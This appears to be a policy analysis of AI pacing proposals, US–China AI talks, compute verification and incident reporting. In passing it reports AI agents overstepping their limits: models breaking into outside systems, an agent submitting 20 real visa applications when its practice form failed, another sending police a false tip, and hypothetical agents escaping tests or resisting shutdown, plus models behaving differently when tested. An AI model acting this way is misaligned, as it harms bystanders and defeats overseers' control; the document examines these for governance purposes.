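Only the third step needs China's cooperation. Amodei divides that step into four levels, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, a critical column by the policy specialist Aditya Sinha. The first level is a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and the last is a full pause. The two in between are tests before release and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

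In November Amodei added a measure that Congress could adopt without China. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, proposed an agenda for the AI talks that the two governments were planning for September. It recommended an emergency line, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on pacing and a statement by both presidents. It also recommended that both countries publish their latest research on keeping AI under control. Publishing this research could work even if only the United States did it, because Chinese developers might build the methods into the open-weight models that people everywhere download.

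| Proposal | Possible without Beijing | Impossible without Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Research into tools for slowing AI | Using those tools on Chinese laboratories |
| Amodei | Embedded evaluators, limits within democracies, a waiting period | Any ban, test, speed limit or pause that China also accepts |
| Center for American Progress | Publishing research on AI control | The emergency line, shared definition, working group and joint statement |

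### How Washington and Beijing responded

On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." On 26 September Trump told reporters that the "United States of America is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. He added that "they", whom he did not clearly identify, wanted to stop American progress because the country was leading China by a lot.

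Bessent's reason would no longer apply if China agreed to pause and the United States could verify that it had. Trump's words suggest he is less open to a joint pause. But if he wants to stay ahead, one should suit him, because the United States would keep its whole lead if both countries stopped for three months. China has more reason to dislike an equal pause, which would keep it in second place.

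Beijing's public response to Amodei's essay was hostile. The Foreign Ministry complained in September about fearmongering, and the Global Times, quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, wrote that the essay sought to "exclude China" from the global governance of AI.

These remarks criticize the essay's plans for containing China, so they aren't evidence of whether Beijing would slow down if Washington did. A better clue is a social media post from the state broadcaster CCTV, which many observers took as a signal before the talks. In it, CCTV set two conditions for discussing AI rules: the United States should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and prove that the rules bind its own companies.

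The first condition is hard for Amodei's plan to meet, because he asks for both a joint slowdown and tighter chip controls in the same essay. The second is easier. The Center for American Progress notes that state attorneys general are already investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and that Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. It also suspects that Chinese leaders are more afraid of an American laboratory losing control of a model than of a Chinese one doing so. If that is right, an American slowdown would give Beijing some of the safety it wants without requiring a concession in return. It might also make Beijing less suspicious of American motives.

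### How far the lead would stretch

Suppose that American models are *L* months ahead and American laboratories stop for *p* months. If Chinese laboratories continue at the same pace, the remaining lead is

*L* − *p*.

Epoch AI puts the average US lead over China since 2023 at seven months. If the United States paused alone for three months, that lead would shrink to four months. A one-year pause would put China five months ahead. If the lead were a year and a half, as Trump claimed, the United States would still be six months ahead after a one-year pause.

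Amodei likewise holds that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead (Bauschard, *The Race to What?*, 2026). In November he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). But in September he described the benefit of slowing down as "an extra year or two" for safety research before models reach critical levels of capability. By his own numbers, the United States usually can't gain that much time unless its lead grows or China slows down.

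Few people propose that everyone stop at once, so it helps to allow for different speeds. Let *u* be the American pace and *r* the Chinese pace, each as a share of normal. After *t* months the lead is

*L* − (*r* − *u*)*t*.

Here is what this gives for a lead of six months:

| What happens | *u* | *r* | The lead runs out after |
|---|---|---|---|
| America stops, China continues as before | 0 | 1 | 6 months |
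| America stops, China speeds up to overtake it | 0 | 1.3 | 4.6 months |
| America stops, China slows by 40% | 0 | 0.6 | 10 months |
| America slows by 20%, China continues as before | 0.8 | 1 | 30 months |
| Both slow by 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 | Never |

The fourth row is the most encouraging for those who want the United States to act alone. A country with a six-month lead can work 20% more slowly for two and a half years before losing it, though it can't stop for that long. This may satisfy people who think safety researchers need only a little longer with each model, but not those who think researchers lack a basic method for controlling superintelligence.

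China's pace also depends partly on America's. Some Chinese developers use distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If American companies stopped producing better models, these developers would have less left to copy as they caught up with the existing ones, so their progress would slow gradually.

A simple model captures this. Let *a* be the share of its normal pace that China could keep up with no copying at all, and assume that the help it gets from copying shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap. If America stops completely, China catches up after

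*T* = *L* × (−ln *a*) / (1 − *a*) months.

If copying provides 40% of China's progress, *a* is 0.6 and a six-month lead lasts about 7.7 months. If copying provides 70%, the lead lasts about 10.3 months. So even heavy dependence on American models wouldn't make a long American pause safe. The true share is uncertain. American companies have reason to overstate it because they want protection from copying, and Chinese companies have reason to understate it because they want credit for their own work.

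Tighter chip controls would lower *r* too. This answers part of Sinha's complaint that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The United States can do both if the controls slow China more than the new rules slow American companies. If Chinese progress fell to 70% of its normal pace, American companies could slow to 80% of theirs and still pull further ahead.

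Timing is a bigger problem, because Chinese companies keep the chips they already have and new controls therefore work slowly. Amodei argues that widening the lead over the next three to five years could give both sides more room to negotiate limits, according to The Indian Express. But he also warns that a swarm of agents could be capable of seizing the internet within a year. Chip controls would do little to reduce a danger that could arrive so soon.

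Export controls on chips might also provoke China to race harder. Sinha cites a model by Roussel and colleagues in which the competitor that is behind stops racing once it fears a catastrophe enough. He concludes that evidence about accidents would do more to slow China than a shortage of chips, and complains that Amodei devotes three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it had little time left to act, and cites a warning that China might then act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects.

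Bauschard also objects to using a single *L*, because a country's lead depends on what is measured. He argues that security depends on particular abilities that the other side can't counter, such as a cyberattack it can't detect. A pause in training would affect some leads more than others. For example, American companies could keep building data centers during a pause and resume training with more computing power than they had when they stopped. They might then regain lost ground quickly, unless China had used the time to build an AI that could improve itself.

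### The companies that paused

In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described a growing view among AI developers that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. Within weeks, two laboratories each slowed down on its own, at least briefly.

OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that after the Hugging Face attack it paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for good results, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies resumed most of the paused training after strengthening their safeguards.

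On 30 November Amodei announced Anthropic's next delay, which didn't follow an accident. The company had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. Investors seemed unworried, as Anthropic's shares were up about 8% that morning, though one morning is weak evidence.

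A company can therefore stop some of its work for several weeks without an agreement with anyone. This doesn't show that the United States could stop for a year. Six weeks is much shorter than most estimates of the American lead, but a year is not. The companies also continued other research and kept selling their existing models. A year-long halt to all work would have required them to explain to investors why they were paying for idle data centers.

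A pause at one company also doesn't stop AI development in the rest of the country. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic was preparing to wait. China could therefore exploit only a delay at one of several American competitors, not a national pause. Testing whether a national pause could hold would require watching what Chinese developers did while every leading American laboratory paused.

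The US government has held back the release of some American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but not their development. It exempted Chinese open-weight models from its voluntary testing framework, according to the Center for American Progress. In this respect, it already restrains American developers more than Chinese ones, without waiting for China.

The effect of competition is clearest in Anthropic's version of the waiting period. The company will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve its successors, although safety research may use it immediately. Amodei wants Congress to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models would take Anthropic past the point where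 it could still stop its AI. Six waits would delay that point by only 84 days, even if no progress happened during them.

The same calculation shows why Amodei wants a law. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, longer than most estimates of the US lead over China. The real loss would be smaller, since researchers can keep working without the new model. METR, the nonprofit that evaluates Anthropic, found in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If researchers lost all of that help while they waited, each wait would set them back by about half its length, or six to nine months over six generations. Because they would still have the previous model, the loss would be even smaller. The United States might therefore be able to adopt Amodei's proposed waiting period alone and stay ahead, but doing so would probably use up much of a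 6-to-12-month lead.

Häggström thinks such calculations are irrelevant because a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do. Supporters call this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Anthropic argues, in a report that Fudan University in Shanghai has analyzed, that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer, because others would carry on. Anthropic wants leading laboratories in several countries to stop together, with verification.

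Much of this disagreement is about whether the example would influence anyone. Amodei believes in a "race to the top", in which good practices at one company push others to copy them, and OpenAI did quickly promise to admit embedded evaluators too. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than a long halt. A unilateral stop by Anthropic might shock Congress into acting, or it might mainly send customers to OpenAI and Google. The short pauses of 2026 can't tell us which is more likely, because they ended before anyone had to decide how to respond.

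### What inspectors would have to check

If the United States can't slow down for long by itself, it needs a way to verify that China has slowed down too. Very large data centers are the easiest thing to find because they need so much electricity and cooling equipment. Belfield estimated in 2024 that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. Few companies can make such chips, and many steps in their production depend on one to three firms. By comparison, each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A registry that numbered every advanced chip, with random checks on the chips' locations, could therefore cover most of what needs to be monitored.

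But inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Sinha writes that a data center training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. He compares the problem with the nuclear test ban of 1963, which left out underground explosions because other countries couldn't reliably detect them from a distance. He concludes that limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement requires a tool to measure that speed, which nobody has built.

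Researchers have proposed parts of a system for verifying how AI chips are used. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of the whole training run, and inspectors could repeat small pieces of the calculation to see whether the records matched the snapshots. If a company claimed to be training a small weather model but the snapshots belonged to a huge language model, the inspectors would find out. Belfield describes a less intrusive check, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to random chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared job, and the auditor learns nothing else about the work.

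Baker, Kulp and colleagues reviewed such methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) and concluded that governments could eventually check large-scale AI development in six largely independent ways. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower protection programs. Anyone cheating would have to defeat all six, but many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined opponent. Governments therefore couldn't verify a slowdown this thoroughly if it began next month.

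These methods also work best for rules about amounts of computing power. Belfield admits that his scheme would make much less sense if developers found far more efficient ways to train AI or learned to spread training across many small sites. Recursive self-improvement makes such efficiency gains more likely, since AI systems could discover better training techniques without a larger data center.

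Embedded evaluators work inside a laboratory, where they might notice what a chip monitor would miss. This arrangement has proved difficult even among Americans. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they have valuable secrets to protect. Laboratories in both countries would be far more reluctant to admit a team that included inspectors from the other.

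Verification doesn't have to be perfect, though, and a lead makes flaws easier to accept. If both countries agreed to stop but China secretly continued on hidden chips at 30% of its normal pace, a six-month American lead would last 20 months, which would give intelligence agencies and whistleblowers time to discover the violation. If the United States cheated, China would fall further behind from the first day, so Beijing might reasonably ask for stricter inspections than Washington does.

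### Draft treaties and their critics

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed plan for a joint halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI, a Californian nonprofit, believes superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone.

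The draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. The threshold in California's AI safety law is a hundred times higher than the treaty's threshold for a ban. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the treaty would ban new training runs larger than a twentieth of that. People could keep using existing models that were safe.

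Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a chip from 2022, to a site that inspectors could monitor. Somebody could hide a group below that limit, but it would take years to train a banned model with it. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and training typically uses perhaps 40% of that, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations.

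MIRI's draft treaty would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, because better methods let a developer do more with fewer chips. These provisions would be the hardest to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't easily tell what ideas researchers are working on, and monitoring this would require intrusive powers over scientists. MIRI accepts that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist, and that progress in AI could make its limits less effective.

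Belfield's plan to reserve advanced chips for countries with certified rules is milder than MIRI's, because frontier development could continue. It also offers governments chips they want now, whereas MIRI's plan offers mainly protection from a catastrophe. Governments that doubt the catastrophe would find Belfield's plan more attractive, but those that expect it would worry that certified laboratories could still build the dangerous system, even if they worked more carefully.

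Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and companies can build it safely. A treaty that verifiably bound China would largely answer the first reason but not the other two. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If Amodei would oppose even that pause, China isn't his main reason for opposing a halt.

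## What have US–China talks on AI produced?

Talks between American and Chinese officials since 2024 have produced a shared statement about nuclear weapons and a promise to set up a line for warnings about AI incidents, but no rules that bind developers in either country. The officials have not publicly discussed anything as ambitious as a verified halt.

### The Biden talks

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. Their delegations met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, where American technical experts met Chinese diplomats who wanted to talk about export controls. Afterwards the White House said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and Beijing said it had complained about American restrictions.

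In a Foreign Affairs essay reproduced in QOSHE's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), Knight and Singer blame a mismatch in expertise and priorities. Sending different people could have fixed the mismatch in expertise but would have done little about priorities, since Beijing presumably sent diplomats because it wanted to discuss chips.

The two sides held no second round before Biden left office, but they cooperated in other ways. In 2024 each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was only a statement in the governments' accounts of the meeting, though *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) calls it a signed agreement.

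The statement required no change in US policy, because the United States had already promised in its published nuclear policy in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop". In return, it gained the same public promise from China. The United States can't check whether China keeps that promise, but China has its own reason to do so, since a leader who lets software launch missiles gives up control of his arsenal.

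### Beijing, New York and Washington

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. After that summit, the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on AI, according to *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026). Bessent said at the time that he wanted to keep the most powerful models from non-state actors.

The two sides first held the dialogue four months later, in New York, as part of the eighth round of trade negotiations. Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese one, according to CCTV. China's Commerce Ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The round also covered tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce. Bessent then told CNBC that the two sides had agreed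 on a hotline for AI incidents. He expected senior officials to discuss AI again in Shenzhen about two months later, according to ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026).

The leaders made this official during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarizes the fact sheet that the White House released late on the Friday. Both describe a dialogue on risks and benefits, another round in November and an incident channel. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua kept calling it artificial intelligence.

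Berkowitz points out that the White House didn't explain which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News reported that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The memorandum could also matter for AI, because an escaped AI agent in a military network might look like an attack.

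Beijing wanted something broader from the talks than a warning line. On 28 September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was willing to continue the dialogue on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", but that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Trump rejects that role for the UN. Both countries can therefore accept talks with each other while disagreeing about who should write rules for the rest of the world.

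### The November meetings

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of the technology. He also said that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and that Americans "should harbor no illusions" about their differences with China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that he said the two countries were still establishing the incident channel.

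Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times (2026). Trump told reporters that both men thought it positive to have guardrails, "at least on a minimal basis". When asked what that meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, in Czech).

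The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and not to let AI carry out major military actions autonomously, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This agreement goes well beyond nuclear weapons, but it rests on Bessent's word. Neither government put it in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and the Chinese account of the meeting included no limits on military systems.

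Even the American version leaves open the main question, raised in Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, of whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation at once. If one approval is enough, a general could authorize a week of drone attacks and let software choose the targets. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't settle the matter either. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

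Also on 20 November, Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In Shenzhen he had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two statements are compatible if he will accept limits he negotiates with Xi but not limits from an international body.

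United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round of their AI dialogue. Neither government appears to have published an account of that round by early December, so it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia.

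### How far up the ladder have the talks gone?

| Level of cooperation | What the talks have produced | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing foreign experts | American technical experts at Geneva | Chinese technical experts on the other side of the table |
| Government dialogue | One round in 2024, one in September 2026 and three meetings of the presidents in 2026 | A published result from the November round |
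| Incident notification | An agreement to set up a channel | Public triggers, staff and procedures |
| Matching national rules | Shared statements on nuclear and, according to Bessent, other military decisions | Published rules that put the military understanding into effect |
| Binding verified agreement | Nothing | Obligations and a means of checking them |

The statements on human control are hard to classify. They resemble matching rules because each country would apply the principle to its own forces, but a president can abandon a statement without repealing anything. The "joint guardrails" could belong on any of the upper three levels, depending on what Trump and Xi mean by them.

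The United States and China have made the most progress on dialogue, but even that is limited. The September round also covered tariffs, and the two governments have published almost nothing about what their experts discussed. Still, they had no regular AI talks at the start of 2026 and had agreed on an incident channel by September, which is faster progress than they made under Biden.

### Did the talks change any American rule?

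The United States does not appear to have delayed any AI rule for the talks. Trump signed his order on voluntary testing on 2 June, before the first meeting of the new dialogue. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose duties do not depend on China. The Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek less than a month after Xi's visit to Washington, and the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

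The closest thing to a postponed measure is the blacklisting of DeepSeek and other Chinese companies, which the administration held back in June. But that measure would have restricted Chinese companies, and the administration had a trade truce to protect as well as the talks on AI.

There is also little sign that the two countries copied each other's rules. China makes companies test and register a model before offering it to the public, whereas Trump's order leaves the decision to the company. In October, Chinese officials proposed export controls with the same computing threshold as California's law, but California had chosen that number a year earlier, and Biden's 2023 order had used it before that. If either country borrowed from the other, it was probably China, which could have done so by reading the American texts.

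The clearest change is in what Trump says. In September he promised that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and in November he announced joint guardrails. Xi may have influenced him, but so may events at home. KJZZ notes that by then Trump had replaced the White House's cyber director after growing technology outages, and his party had just lost heavily in an election where AI mattered to many voters. The guardrails have no content yet, so nobody can tell whether they would require any US regulation.

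### Are Bessent's two positions consistent?

In April Bessent accused Sanders of inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI. In November Bessent planned to exchange testing practices with the Chinese government. The two positions are consistent if he objected to letting Chinese people decide American rules, because governments that compare testing methods still make their own decisions. But Xue Lan and Zeng Yi couldn't decide American rules either, so on this reading his complaint didn't apply to the panel.

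If he objected to any Chinese advice, the same objection applies to his own plan. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has found that some models behave better when they can tell they are being tested, and has worked out how to disguise a test. If CAISI learned this in the dialogue and started using disguised tests, Chinese input would have affected the US government's testing of American models more directly than anything said on Sanders's panel has.

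Bessent would have a better defense if he argued that officials should control the conversation, which he didn't do in April. Officials can prepare with the companies, decide what to disclose and insist on something useful in return. A senator who hosts a public panel gives Chinese speakers an audience and learns only what they choose to say. This argument supports having officials handle sensitive exchanges themselves, but it is a weak objection to an event where nobody revealed how to build or test a particular model.

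### What should the two countries share?

Sheehan calls his proposal "AI safety in parallel". He doubts that the two countries can reach binding, enforceable agreements now, so he wants each to make its own AI safer for its own security, whatever the other does. Talks would help by spreading methods for finding and reducing dangers, and by showing each government what the other was doing.

His approach doesn't require Americans to trust Chinese assurances. If Chinese officials say they test for a certain danger, American experts can ask how, and the answers will often show whether anybody has thought seriously about it. The answers don't prove that China will act, but they are useful evidence when combined with a judgment about its interests. The approach depends on both sides sending people who know enough to ask and answer such questions, and in Geneva only the Americans did.

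Sheehan also offers a test for deciding what to share. If a technique makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, Americans should probably want even an adversary to adopt it. As a rough calculation, suppose a 2% gain in capability is worth the same as 2% more computing power, and computing power grows fourfold a year. The technique would then bring Chinese developers about five days closer. If Chinese models account for 30 units of risk to Americans, making them 25% safer would remove 7.5 units. Most people would accept that trade, but nobody can measure safety this precisely, and officials who disagree about China will give different estimates for the same technique.

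Knight and Singer draw a clearer line. They want the two countries to share how they look for risks but not what they find. One way to look for risks is a "wet-lab proxy study", which measures whether an AI model would help someone make a dangerous substance. Researchers with different levels of skill work in a secure laboratory, some with help from a model and some with only the published literature, and the organizers compare their results. American and Chinese scientists could discuss how to secure the laboratory and which harmless substances can stand in for dangerous ones, but not how the experts got useful answers out of the model.

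The essay applies the same idea to safeguards. Officials could compare filters that block harmful content, or limits on what an AI agent may do, because these work outside the model. They would not compare anything that requires access to a model's inner workings. Americans have an interest in better Chinese safeguards. QOSHE cites US government research in which common tricks for getting around safeguards produced harmful responses from a DeepSeek model 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American models. The benefit is limited, though, because users can often remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

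Knight and Singer cite as a precedent the case of He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, the Chinese government punished him, outlawed unauthorized editing of this kind and brought many of its written rules close to Western ones. The case is good evidence that China will adopt foreign safety standards when a scandal embarrasses it. It is weaker evidence that official talks work, because much of the pressure came from scientists' public condemnation.

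*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), a more technical study by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, supports part of this approach. It considers whether joint research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm, and concludes that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation. A protocol might, for instance, specify the steps a laboratory should take before releasing a model, without revealing the results of any step.

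Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices could fit within these limits if it focuses on procedures. Comparing the actual tests would be riskier, because a good test of whether a model can help make biological weapons contains much of what a weapon maker would want to know. Neither government has publicly mentioned joint work on verification. That is a missed opportunity, because both would have to trust the monitoring equipment before agreeing to any limit on training.

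### What the incident channel would need

Some people have compared the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone", a teleprinter link that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963. Written messages gave translators time to get the wording right, and operators at both ends sent test messages every hour. American experience with China is less encouraging. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

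A channel for AI incidents therefore needs people on duty who can read a technical report and quickly reach someone with authority. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Regular drills would cost almost nothing and would show whether anyone responds to an alert.

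The triggers are harder to write, because a duty to report "serious incidents" lets each side decide that its own incidents aren't serious. Triggers based on observable events leave less room for argument. The two governments could agree to warn each other whenever an AI agent enters computers in the other country without permission, or whenever a developer loses the ability to shut an agent down. Each government can pass on only what it knows, so the channel also depends on companies reporting incidents at home.

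A government that had ordered a cyberattack might also send a false warning, claiming that an agent had escaped from a test. So the recipient should be able to ask for evidence, such as records of when the developer noticed the escape and how it tried to stop the agent. A channel that did not allow follow-up questions would help in genuine accidents, but it would also give attackers an excuse.

### Delay, spying and export controls

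Skeptics think that Beijing can use talks to stall. The slow pace is some evidence for this. Six months passed between Biden's first agreement with Xi to talk and the Geneva meeting, and the sentence on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. But slow talks harm the United States only if it postpones something in the meantime, and it kept adopting rules and restrictions throughout 2026. The danger would grow if members of Congress began delaying their own bills because of Trump's joint guardrails.

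The suspicion that China uses talks to gather intelligence is harder to test, because successful intelligence gathering stays secret. The talks so far seem to have offered few opportunities, since diplomats in Geneva and trade officials in New York were unlikely to learn secrets about training methods. Specialists could learn more from an exchange of testing practices, which is why the limits proposed by Knight and Singer matter. Americans would learn from such an exchange too, and they have a lot to find out about models that Chinese laboratories use only internally.

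The fear that talks will weaken export controls has the most evidence, though that evidence mostly shows what Beijing wants. Beijing sought relief from the controls in Geneva, and the two governments have now made the AI dialogue part of trade negotiations, where China would naturally ask for chips. Sheehan says the United States should walk away if chips are all Chinese officials want to discuss. Knight and Singer want a narrow, stable conversation that doesn't depend on the rest of the relationship, which is nearly the opposite of the present arrangement.

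Beijing has not yet got what it wanted from these talks. Trump allowed sales of the H200 chip months before the new dialogue began, and in November his administration tightened the rules while the dialogue was under way. After Shenzhen, Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips. Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none.

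A less obvious drawback is that Beijing now cites the leaders' understandings to object to American measures. China's Commerce Ministry said the November chip rule violates them, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The trade truce already gave Beijing grounds for that complaint without the AI dialogue, but each new joint statement gives it another text to quote.

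Washington could also make concessions to China without changing any rules. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented overseas data centers by the end of 2027, so it matters a great deal how strictly the Commerce Department enforces the November rule. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, told The Straits Times that Beijing was being patient while the United States decided what to do. If the department started approving licenses freely around 10 January 2027, when the trade truce expires, skeptics would have better evidence than the talks have given them so far.

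## Which comes first, domestic rules or international agreement?

The U.S. government can warn China about an AI accident only if it knows the accident happened. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, therefore told VOA that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Only then could the two governments agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. If he is right, a system for notifying each other depends on domestic regulation, while people who want American rules to wait for China assume the opposite.

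Governments have more trouble learning of AI accidents than of the accidents covered by the older arrangements that people cite as models. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, draws on such arrangements. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend learning from a 1998 agreement under which the American and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. A navy soon finds out if one of its ships has hit a fishing boat, but most advanced AI agents belong to private companies, and a government may learn of an accident months later or never.

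### From an accident to a warning

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and enters a Shanghai hospital's network. Several people have to act before the Chinese government gets a useful warning, and US law requires very little of them.

| Step | US law in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The company notices the escape | No federal duty to look for one |
| The company tells a government | State laws only, and only for some incidents |
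| A state passes the report to Washington | California may do this but doesn't have to |
| Federal specialists judge how serious it is | Voluntary guidance |
| Officials decide whether to tell Beijing | The president can, but there is no public threshold |

Companies can take a long time to notice incidents involving their own models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and Anthropic told the department in October. Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder in July. The company detected this in late September and informed the police in early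 October.

California's 15-day deadline wouldn't have prevented that delay, because the 15 days start when a developer discovers an incident. A company that monitors its agents poorly can discover an incident months after it happens and still meet the deadline. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that six companies that signed a voluntary White House accord in September have agreed to announce better internal controls by 31 December.

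The visa applications led the White House to demand reports. On 9 October its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that notifying the government was "not optional". But *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) points out that the statement didn't make clear what would happen to a company that failed to report. A task force also can't create a legal duty by issuing a statement. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October essay on what the channel needs, Lee and Hedlin write that no federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities.

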